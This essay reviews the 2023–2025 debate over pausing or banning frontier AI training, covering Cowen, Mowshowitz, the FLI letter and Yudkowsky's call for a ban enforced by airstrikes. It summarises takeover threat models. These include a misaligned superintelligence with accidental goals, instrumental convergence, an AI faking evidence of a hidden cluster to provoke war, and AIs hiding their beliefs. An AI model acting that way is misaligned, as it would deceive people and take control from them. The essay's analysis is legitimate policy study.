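Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, was harsher. In *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*, he reduced Cowen's reasoning to the claim that because nobody has any idea what will happen, it will be fine. He tried three ways to make sense of the argument and rejected them all, using the hypothetical example of a hundred-mile-long alien starship heading for Earth.

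The first version is a base-rate argument that AI probably won't kill humanity because no major invention has. Alexander replied that one could just as well count the dozen or so times a more intelligent human species replaced its predecessor, which gives a base rate near 100%. Choosing one comparison over the other requires an argument, and Cowen had not given one.

The second version estimates the risk by counting possible outcomes. If the starship's visit could end in a hundred ways and only one of them is slaughter, the risk seems to be 1%. But anyone can lower that number by inventing more harmless endings, and the endings may not be equally likely.

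Under the third version, a danger counts as zero until somebody proves it. Alexander compared this to early 2020, when nobody had yet studied whether the new coronavirus spread between humans, so doctors said there was no evidence that it did.

He put the chance of extinction from AI at 33% and reasonably asked what number Cowen meant by "distant possibility". His own rule for total ignorance is less convincing. He wrote that a person who knows nothing about a statement should give it a 50% chance, but three outcomes that exclude one another can't each have a 50% chance. The answer depends on how one divides the possibilities, which is what he had objected to in the second version. One of Mowshowitz's readers drew the safer conclusion that if people really are radically uncertain, optimists should become more pessimistic and pessimists more optimistic.

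All three of Alexander's versions concern the probability of disaster. Cowen's case is stronger as a comparison between policies, which doesn't require AI to be safe. If nobody can foresee the long-term effects of building AI, the same is true of delaying it. A delay might let a dictatorship take the lead or leave humanity without AI's help against some other catastrophe. Without useful forecasts for either policy, one might reasonably rely on the historical record, in which new technology has mostly been good and attempts to suppress it mostly bad. Mowshowitz recognised this as the outlook of Cowen's book *Stubborn Attachments*, and he accepts that record as a guide for everything short of very powerful AI.

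Cowen abandons his agnosticism when he predicts that the good will considerably outweigh the bad, that AI may prolong American leadership, and that negotiations will fail. Since he makes forecasts himself, he can't dismiss other people's merely because they are forecasts. In *Response to Tyler Cowen on AI risk*, Leopold Aschenbrenner, a researcher who later joined OpenAI's safety staff, recalled that Cowen had also thought it impossible to predict when AGI might come, while several people who had expected rapid progress were now worried about AI.

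Aschenbrenner also reported Cowen's complaint that Alexander and Mowshowitz had not reasoned historically or dealt with China. Alexander did fail to deal with China, but the complaint is too harsh on Mowshowitz. Aschenbrenner accepted that America must stay ahead. He argued that AGI would be the most powerful weapon ever made, and that the history of nuclear near-accidents shows why its owner must be able to control it. He put the chance of an existential catastrophe at about 5% over 20 years, and wanted a huge research effort on control together with independent testing of new models.

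### What the letter asked for

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, dated its letter 22 March 2023, and it became news a week later. *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) called on all AI laboratories "to immediately pause for at least 6 months" the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4. The pause was to be public and verifiable and to include all key actors. If they could not arrange it quickly, governments were to impose a moratorium. Other AI research could continue. During the pause, laboratories and outside experts would write shared safety protocols, which independent auditors would then enforce. The institute also wanted new regulators, tracking of large computing facilities and liability for harm caused by AI.

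Kahn (2023) reported more than 1,100 signatories on 29 March, among them Elon Musk, Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and Stability AI head Emad Mostaque. The researchers included Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award winner, and Stuart Russell of Berkeley. The Decoder counted three people from DeepMind in the early list and nobody from OpenAI. Some of the first signatures were suspected fakes, and the institute stopped adding names while it checked. Yudkowsky declined to sign because he thought six months was far too short.

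The institute had not defined "more powerful than GPT-4". OpenAI was keeping the model's size and computing power secret, so an outsider could not have known exactly where the limit was, let alone verified that a competitor had stayed below it.

### A small pause as practice

In *On the FLI AI-Risk Open Letter*, Mowshowitz supported the letter, although he thought the pause itself would do very little. Companies could still collect data, improve their techniques, tune existing models and build plug-ins. They could also use the idle computers to improve GPT-4. OpenAI would have almost six months of extra progress to draw on when it eventually trained GPT-5. He therefore thought that anyone who predicted terrible damage to progress had misunderstood the proposal or the industry, though he acknowledged that the misunderstanding might be his own.

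Mowshowitz wanted the pause to be a first act of coordination. He thought the biggest obstacle to cooperation is often that nobody expects the others to cooperate, and that companies that had paused together once would have a reason to expect it. He endorsed the physicist Jess Riedel's comparison with the Asilomar conference of 1975, where biologists agreed on rules for experiments with recombinant DNA after a voluntary halt. The biologists acted before anyone had shown that the experiments were dangerous. Mowshowitz thought AI companies would also have to act before the danger was shown, because "when it isn't too early, it is already too late".

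He also had a practical reason for wanting to stop training in particular. Training a leading model takes a lot of money, time, expertise and specialised equipment, and he thought at most four organisations could train anything stronger than GPT-4 in the next six months. By contrast, almost anybody can build on a finished model, and once a model like Llama is in circulation, nobody can control what people do with it.

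This piece of his argument has only partly held up. Since 2024, companies have got much of their progress from further reinforcement learning on existing models and from letting models reason for longer before they answer. Mowshowitz expected companies to keep tuning their models during a pause, which was one reason he thought it would barely slow progress. Such tuning still takes a lot of computing power, so large computing facilities remain a possible point of control. But a rule that covered only the first, longest stage of training would now miss much of this work.

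A commenter who had seen the letter being prepared endorsed nearly all of this on the LessWrong copy of Mowshowitz's post. The commenter had hoped to make it common knowledge that many people feared whatever came after GPT-4, and expected 100,000 signatures. The institute's page now shows 31,810 signatures.

### Jobs, extinction and the burden of proof

One of Mowshowitz's two main complaints was that the institute had listed propaganda and lost jobs alongside the loss of human control over civilisation. He thought these dangers needed very different remedies, but he was confident that the institute had mixed them deliberately, since a pause is a possible first step against both. When the economist Adam Ozimek attacked the letter as a way of protecting jobs, Mowshowitz agreed that it would be a terrible proposal if that were its purpose.

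The mixture did not win over many of the people it might have been meant for. Emily Bender, a linguist whose paper on the dangers of language models is the letter's first reference, objected to the institute's longtermism, the view that the far future should weigh heavily in present decisions. She said people could control ChatGPT by not offering it as an easily accessible source of false information. Mowshowitz mocked the idea that an unspecified "us" would simply switch it off. His question about who would do that is fair, but it applies equally to a pause.

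Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, gave a fuller argument in *A misleading open letter about sci-fi AI dangers ignores the real risks*, published on AI Snake Oil. They paired each speculative harm with a present one. People were already relying on false answers. The news site CNET, for example, had used an automated tool to draft 77 personal finance articles and later found errors in 41. Companies had used artists' work without payment, and chatbots were leaking confidential information. They thought a pause in training would fix none of this, and that containment suits nuclear weapons better than language models, which were getting cheaper by the month. A compressed version of Llama already ran on a 2020 laptop.

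Mowshowitz quoted only Narayanan's short Twitter summary and answered it with sarcasm about having "the wrong affectations", his poorest reply in the post. Narayanan and his co-author were right that connected chatbots would be easy to attack, as the Zapier exploit showed within weeks. But Mowshowitz could have pointed out that running a small model on a laptop does not mean anyone can cheaply train the strongest one.

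Mowshowitz's other complaint was about the burden of proof. The institute wanted developers to build powerful systems only once people were confident that the effects would be positive and the risks manageable. He thought no technology with wide social effects could pass that test, so the standard was close to a ban. He thought it was reasonable to want a ban, but that people who want one should say so openly.

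The criticism is right, but it also applies to the wording Mowshowitz offered instead. He would have allowed development only when people were "certain" that a system could be contained and posed no existential risk. He said that nobody knew how to establish this, and two weeks earlier he had accepted that no evidence can reduce a risk to zero. Later in the post that proposed this wording, he asked only for "acceptably little" risk and highly robust checks, which a developer might conceivably satisfy.

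The institute later took the more direct course with its *Statement on Superintelligence*, dated September 2025, which calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely. The statement has 134,015 signatures.

### The serious objections

Mowshowitz granted that regulation has a terrible record of achieving what its supporters want, but said it is rather good at slowing things down, which might be what people need in this case. That helps only if the rules slow the dangerous work. A regulator could instead delay useful applications while the training of larger models continued.

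He also conceded that a prohibition strong enough to work for years might require nightmarish surveillance and protect the companies already in the lead, and he knew of no solution that avoided this. But he denied that the first six months would have these effects, because the government would not be enforcing the pause. He misread the letter, which he had reproduced in full. The institute had asked governments to step in if the companies did not agree quickly, and he did not expect them to agree.

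Cowen, who had begun collecting arguments against the letter, warned that temporary government programmes tend to become permanent. Mowshowitz answered that people can call for a cease-fire before negotiating the trade agreements that will follow it. This is a good answer to those who demanded every detail in advance, but a weaker one to the worry about permanence, since Mowshowitz had just argued that nobody could meet the letter's conditions for resuming.

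The most technical objection is the hardware overhang, computing power that builds up unused during a pause. Matthew Barnett, of the research group Epoch AI, explained the danger in a Twitter thread that Mowshowitz praised as concrete and thoughtful. A ban on large training runs stops companies from training larger models, but algorithms and chips keep improving. When the ban ends, companies can immediately train a model far stronger than any before it. Barnett thought it much safer to advance in small steps, so that researchers can test their safety methods on each slightly stronger model. A government might also lift the ban suddenly, for instance in a war.

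Mowshowitz accepted the objection for long pauses but dismissed it for this one, because the length of the pause makes a great difference. If the computing power available for the largest run doubles every six months, the next run could be twice as large as the last one after a six-month pause, and 64 times as large after a three-year pause.

That settles the matter only for a six-month pause, and Mowshowitz valued the pause because it might lead to longer and stronger restrictions, which would create a large overhang. Aschenbrenner's point about arms control raises the same difficulty. He argued that the United States and the Soviet Union could safely reduce their arsenals because each kept thousands of warheads, so cheating gained little. When technology is changing fast and everyone else has stopped, a cheater can overtake them. The danger is small with four capable organisations and a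 six-month pause, but it grows each year as training gets cheaper. Mowshowitz admitted that there were "no easy answers" and pointed out that the alternative was a race at full speed.

Barnett also feared that a pause would let rivals catch up with OpenAI, which would then be tempted to cut corners instead of slowing down when its models became dangerous. Mowshowitz doubted that OpenAI was ahead in anything that mattered for the long term, and said that a lead which six months could erase wasn't worth much. He also doubted that OpenAI would give up its lead at the right moment. He has been proved right about the lead, since Google and Anthropic caught up even though nobody paused.

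Barnett thought it would be obvious when AI was becoming dangerous, so people could save any delays until then. Mowshowitz did not expect such a clear warning. In a later exchange, Barnett conceded that delaying now might make it easier to delay again, which is close to Mowshowitz's main argument for the letter.

Aschenbrenner thought no catastrophe was imminent, and he worried that if people called for a halt too early, others might not listen when one was needed. He also thought that a pause might work only once, and that it would be better to save it for when more good safety researchers could use the time. Mowshowitz mentioned the worry about false alarms but did not answer it directly. The larger number of signatures in 2025 suggests that the first letter did not exhaust public sympathy, though it is little evidence of whether companies or governments would respond to a second alarm.

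Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist who was spending the year at OpenAI working on safety, put four questions to the letter's signatories in *If AI scaling is to be shut down*. He was writing in a personal capacity.

Aaronson asked whether the same reasoning would have stopped the printing press. Mowshowitz answered with "a Big No", because the press could not have ended humanity, but he regretted that the letter's other worries made the question fair. Aaronson also asked why the pause should last six months. A colleague had told him that researchers were tired of their papers on one model becoming obsolete when the next came out, and he joked that six months was just long enough to get papers into conferences. Mowshowitz said that six weeks would achieve nothing and that nobody would agree to six years. His answer explains why people might accept six months, but not what they could finish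 in that time.

The question of when training could safely resume troubled Mowshowitz more, and his answer was the "acceptably little" risk described above. Aaronson's last question was for signatories who had ridiculed GPT as stupid and now called it dangerous. It did not apply to Mowshowitz, who had been impressed all along. Aaronson did not rule out a pause, and said that one major tragedy caused by a generative model might persuade him. But he could imagine GPT-5 saving the world as easily as destroying it, and saw no reason to think destruction a thousand times likelier. One of his readers pointed out that it would not have to be, since even odds would be alarming enough.

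### No pause, and the proposals of 2026

Mowshowitz wrote that he thought a pause unlikely, and none was agreed. In April 2023 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that the company was not training GPT-5 and would not be for some time. In May Google announced that it was training Gemini, and in December it reported that the largest version beat GPT-4 on most benchmarks. For a while, then, OpenAI may have done roughly what the letter asked without promising anything. This fits Mowshowitz's view that a halt matters little without an agreement. Whether an agreement would have led to further ones remains untested.

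Companies did start to coordinate in another way. In July 2023 seven of them, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, promised the White House that outsiders would help test their systems before release. None promised to stop training, so the commitments were closer to Aschenbrenner's proposal than to the institute's.

Lawmakers have since proposed stronger government limits. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Transformer, 2026) describes three major proposals that were before the US Congress at the start of December, none of them law. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require a company to get approval before releasing an advanced model, but not before training it. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, comes closest to the pause letter because it would let the government require limits on how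 fast capabilities grow. Most of its measures would take effect after 18 months, whereas the institute wanted a six-month pause to start immediately.

Some campaigners have gone to court instead. *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (Claims Journal, 2026) reports that Public Citizen and other non-profits sued the leading American developers in San Francisco on 12 November 2026 under California's laws on unfair business practices. The plaintiffs want to block further development of the most advanced models, and cite the companies' leaders on the threat to humanity, much as the institute quoted OpenAI in 2023. One of the defendants is SpaceX, whose chief executive, Musk, signed the pause letter.

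## Whether to enforce a halt: Yudkowsky's TIME article

On 29 March 2023 TIME published Yudkowsky's *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough. We Need to Shut it All Down*. Yudkowsky had refused to sign the pause letter, and he called instead for an indefinite, worldwide ban on large training runs, which states would enforce by bombing data centres if nothing else worked. Mowshowitz responded in a companion post in early April. He shared most of Yudkowsky's fears and admired his honesty, but did not fully endorse the proposal and would have worded it differently.

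### The argument

Yudkowsky had been even gloomier a year before. In a post dated April Fool's Day 2022, he announced that MIRI's new strategy was "death with dignity", as Kraus (2025), in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, recalls. What gave him "a tiny flash of hope" in 2023 was hearing that people outside the industry, when they first learned of the risk, said that maybe nobody should build AGI. His argument in TIME runs as follows:

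1. If anyone builds an AI much smarter than people using anything like present methods, the most likely result is that everyone dies. Nobody knows how to make such a system care about people, and one that doesn't care will put the atoms in their bodies to other uses.
2. Learning to build one safely could take 30 years or more. AI needed over 60 years to reach its present abilities, and safety might reasonably need half as long.
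3. Humanity can't learn from a failed first attempt, because nobody would survive it.
4. Nobody can calculate where the danger begins, so a laboratory might cross the line without noticing.
5. Researchers who fear a catastrophe keep working because they expect others to go on without them.

Yudkowsky concluded that governments must ban large training runs everywhere, with no exception for their own militaries. He wanted them to track all sales of GPUs, the chips used to train large models, and to keep lowering the limit on computing power as algorithms improve. If a country outside the agreement builds a large cluster of these chips, he wrote, member countries should be willing to "destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike".

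Yudkowsky mostly asserted the first premise. He compared humanity's position to a ten-year-old playing chess against a top program, which explains why people would lose to a hostile superhuman AI, but not why the AI would be hostile. One of Mowshowitz's readers on LessWrong pointed out that the article omits the two standard reasons to expect hostility. The first, orthogonality, is that an extremely intelligent system can have any goal. The second, instrumental convergence, is that almost any goal gives a system a use for resources, which is the reasoning behind ARC's test. The reader found it hard to blame people who were unconvinced. Another reader objected that developers already train chatbots to balance many concerns, whereas the feared machine pursues one thing without limit.

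A different objection applies to the second premise. Engineers usually learn from the failures of things they have built, so they might learn little about the systems they fear during a 30-year ban. Researchers could still study smaller models under Yudkowsky's limit, but Anthropic had argued that some dangers appear only in large ones.

### Is a treaty backed by force a call for violence?

Many of the loudest critics accused Yudkowsky of calling for violence. Mowshowitz thought this misused the phrase, which ordinarily means urging people to commit unlawful attacks or urging a state to start a war. Almost everyone wants police to enforce the law, and in his view laws, property and treaties all ultimately rest on the threat of force. He argued that a state would threaten to bomb a data centre so that nobody would build one, just as it is willing to shoot bank robbers so that people won't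 rob banks.

Mowshowitz urged readers not to commit any violence over AI, and was confident that Yudkowsky agreed. He also had a practical reason to define "violence" narrowly. If all law enforcement counts as violence, anyone who supports regulation has already endorsed violence and can no longer plainly condemn a private attack on a laboratory. The writer Mike Solana had accused AI-safety advocates both of being likely to get someone killed and of not believing their own warnings, since they had not killed anyone. Mowshowitz noted that, by this reasoning, they are to blame whatever they do.

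The comparison with policing works only for countries that sign the treaty. A bank robber is subject to the law that the police enforce, but a state that never signed the treaty isn't bound by it. In a note he added on 31 March, Yudkowsky conceded that most international agreements bind only their signatories, and that an alliance's threat to strike an outsider would be "extraordinary".

His precedent was Israel's 1981 bombing of Iraq's unfinished Osirak reactor. But Iraq had signed the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and Israel had not, and the UN Security Council condemned the attack. Iraq also had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with.

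Self-defence is a better argument than law enforcement. One reader imagined the United States developing a virus that would kill everyone it infected, and ignoring the rest of the world's pleas to stop. Other countries would seem entitled to destroy the laboratory, regardless of which treaties the United States had signed. Yudkowsky applied the principle to his own country too. In an answer that Mowshowitz had quoted in *AI #4*, he said that if China sabotaged American AGI projects, the US government should privately tell China that it wasn't too upset. But self-defence requires good evidence of the threat, and in 2023 governments had far less evidence about AI than they would have about such a virus.

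### The risk of nuclear war

VICE's *AI Theorist Says Nuclear War Preferable to Developing Advanced AI* said Yudkowsky wanted to threaten to "nuke" countries that would not stop. Mowshowitz correctly replied that Yudkowsky had not called for any use of nuclear weapons. Yudkowsky meant a conventional strike, carried out even if the target threatened nuclear retaliation, and he supported the taboo on using nuclear weapons first.

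VICE's headline is more accurate than its report. Yudkowsky wanted governments to say openly that preventing extinction by AI mattered more than preventing a full nuclear exchange, and that they would "run some risk" of one. Mowshowitz's denial settles who would fire first, but an exchange would kill people on both sides.

A critic on the Effective Altruism Forum argued that such threats would not work. If China threatened to bomb Silicon Valley unless the United States closed OpenAI within six months, the critic put the chance that America would comply at under 1%. America would suspect a bluff and fear that giving in would invite further demands, and it would probably speed up its research and hide its data centres. China would then have to back down or risk nuclear war. The Osirak raid offers some support for this argument, since the political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer has argued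 that it led Iraq to begin a determined secret weapons programme. Yudkowsky, by contrast, thought that without the raid Iraq might have had nuclear weapons when it invaded Kuwait.

Yudkowsky answered that the allies must announce in advance exactly what they would attack. He argued that if they believed a Russian cluster might kill their own people, they would bomb it despite the threat of retaliation, and that the worst case would be Russia expecting them to back down. This makes a bluff less likely than in the critic's example. But a state can believe a threat and still defy it, particularly if it thinks AGI would decide the next war.

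The critic's other objections are harder to answer. Governments frightened enough to risk nuclear war over AI would also be willing to spend enormous sums on safety research, impose sanctions and cut off a country's supply of chips. An AI trying to wipe out humanity could exploit the policy by faking evidence of a hidden cluster in a nuclear state. Yudkowsky presented the airstrike as a last resort but didn't explain what the allies should try first.

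### "The only known sane proposal"

Mowshowitz wrote that for anyone who accepts Yudkowsky's beliefs about the physical world and the danger of further large training runs, the plan was "the only known sane proposal there is to be made". The critic had similarly called it plausible for someone who puts the chance of doom near 100%. Both may have conceded too much, because someone certain that AGI would kill everyone could still reject a threat likely to start a war without stopping the training. Yudkowsky did not expect governments to adopt his plan, and wrote that he expected everyone to die.

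Mowshowitz was less certain of doom than Yudkowsky. He put a substantial probability on extinction, and thought a superintelligence would most likely wipe out everything of value even if people first solved some seemingly impossible problems. He strongly endorsed global caps on the size of training runs, but he did not think they were the only path with a substantial chance of survival, and there were limits to what he would sacrifice for them.

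He was also more optimistic about enforcement. He thought a deal would serve China's national interest, and that countries could probably keep to one without bombing anything or creating a "dystopian nightmare". Days earlier he had conceded that a lasting prohibition might need nightmarish surveillance, and he did not explain what had changed his mind. A commenter writing as a Chinese person replied that China's intellectuals did not take AI safety seriously, and that Beijing would see any treaty as a way to keep America ahead. That November, China joined the United States and others in signing the Bletchley Declaration, which acknowledges that advanced AI could do catastrophic harm but commits nobody to a limit on training.

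### How soon?

Much of Mowshowitz's hope came from thinking that dangerously capable systems might be harder to build than people expected, and so take longer to arrive. If they arrived soon, he had trouble imagining a good outcome.

Mowshowitz had given his view of timelines in *AI #4*, in response to the writer Ben Landau-Taylor. Landau-Taylor argued that nobody had substantial evidence for predicting AGI within 5 to 10 years, and that adding up many people's intuitions did not create any. Mowshowitz largely agreed. He wrote that anyone who thought such a timescale impossible was not paying attention, but that calling it probable "seems unjustified". He added that if weeks like the one that brought GPT-4 kept coming, "who knows what happens".

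They did keep coming. The forecast is still open in late 2026, since five years from that post is March 2028 and ten years is March 2033. But AI agents now often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and METR thinks it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research. Mowshowitz was right to insist that fast progress was possible. His doubt was about the evidence available in March 2023, so later events can't refute it, but it would be hard to defend now. The people who called AGI by 2033 probable have better anticipated the years since. By his own reasoning, this should make him more worried, because slow progress was one of his main reasons for hope.

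### The price of saying it

If he had shared all of Yudkowsky's beliefs, Mowshowitz would have asked for the same treaty but left out the two sentences that critics quoted most. He accepted that this would have made the article less stark. One reader thought leaving out the mention of an airstrike would only have raised the question of how anyone could enforce the ban. Another said Yudkowsky should have worked out a detailed plan with policy experts before making vague references to nuclear war in a mass-market magazine.

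Mowshowitz was more critical of what Yudkowsky did afterwards. Yudkowsky felt obliged to answer every hypothetical question about what his beliefs would justify, and joked that he would otherwise lose his "magic powers". Mowshowitz compared him to a chatbot whose users try every prompt to get something terrible out of it. He thought no human would look good under that treatment, and that some of the questioners wanted only a damaging quotation. He also thought at least two of the answers were wrong and unwise. But he chose not to repeat the worst examples, so readers would have to find the answers themselves to judge that criticism.

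Cowen took the article's openness as a sign that Yudkowsky was not so intelligent, so he suggested that people rethink what intelligence is and what it is good for. Mowshowitz replied that if high intelligence means hiding one's true beliefs, Cowen should consider what highly intelligent AIs might hide. The retort is good, but neither remark helps decide whether Yudkowsky was right about AI.

Bluntness did bring attention. On 30 March a reporter, whom The Independent identified as Peter Doocy, told the White House press secretary that an expert was predicting that "literally everyone on Earth will die" without an indefinite pause, and asked whether she agreed that this did not sound good. The White House's *Press Briefing by Press Secretary Karine Jean-Pierre* (2023) records laughter, then her remark on his delivery. When he asked whether the idea was crazy, she said that the government had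 a comprehensive process in place and had published a blueprint in October. Mowshowitz likened her response to *Don't Look Up*, a film in which people in power shrug off an approaching comet. Her answer committed the government to nothing new, but he still counted the question as a sign that boldness can work.

He also cited a poll in which 46% of Americans were at least somewhat concerned that AI could end human life. He thought it was common sense that such people might want to scale AI back. The figure is correct. In early April the polling company YouGov asked 20,810 adults, and 19% were very concerned and 27% somewhat concerned. YouGov had first asked them about the pause letter, mentioning "profound risks". Because that might have alarmed them, it ran a second poll without the introduction and got 46% again.

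In the second poll, 57% supported a six-month pause when the question gave no arguments for or against it, which fits Mowshowitz's inference. But AI came only fifth among nine possible causes of extinction. Two-thirds of the respondents were concerned about nuclear weapons, so the poll offers no support for risking a nuclear exchange to stop AI. Concern then fell, to 43% when YouGov repeated the question in November 2023 and to 36% in its late-2024 survey, according to MarketingProfs' *How Concerned Are Americans About AI?*

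### The case restated in 2025

In September 2025 Yudkowsky and Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book that supplies much of the reasoning missing from the TIME article. They argue that developers grow a model instead of designing it. Training strengthens whatever mixture of drives happens to produce the desired behaviour, and in new circumstances those drives can produce different behaviour. Evolution, for example, selected humans for having descendants, but humans love ice cream and use birth control. In their view, a superintelligence with similarly accidental goals would almost certainly use the Earth for those goals instead of keeping people alive. Nobody could then fix the mistake, just as engineers cannot retrieve a space probe after launch to repair it.

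They still propose a worldwide ban, with force as the last resort. They would also prohibit publishing some research, and they set the limit on unmonitored computing power so low that Mowshowitz asked whether he was going to destroy the world with nine GPUs.

In *Book Review* (2025), Mowshowitz recommended the book to everyone and said he would add only the word "probably" to its thesis that if anyone builds it, everyone dies. He again declined to endorse the ban because he was not convinced it was the only way. Instead, he wanted governments to start building the ability to negotiate and enforce a treaty, and to find out whether they need one. This immediate request was more modest than the global training limits he had supported in 2023, although he still thought the best solution was for everyone to agree not to build superintelligence yet.

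He did not say what evidence would make him support the ban. That is a serious gap, because he also warned that nobody knows when people will have become too dependent on AI to turn back, so a government that waits for clear proof could act too late.

Other readers also preferred the explanation of the risk to the proposals. The review *I enjoyed most of IABIED* praised the book's first two parts as the best general explanation of the risk and advised skipping the third, on the proposals. Asterisk's *More Was Possible* reported that more mainstream safety organisations considered the policies unworkable and ruinous for the world economy. Mowshowitz thought governments could monitor any hardware they chose if they all wanted to, and claimed that the rules would restrict daily life less than Britain's Online Safety Act. One reader complained that he gave no support for that comparison. Mowshowitz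 also admitted that he did not know what to do in the long run about consumer GPUs and decentralised training.
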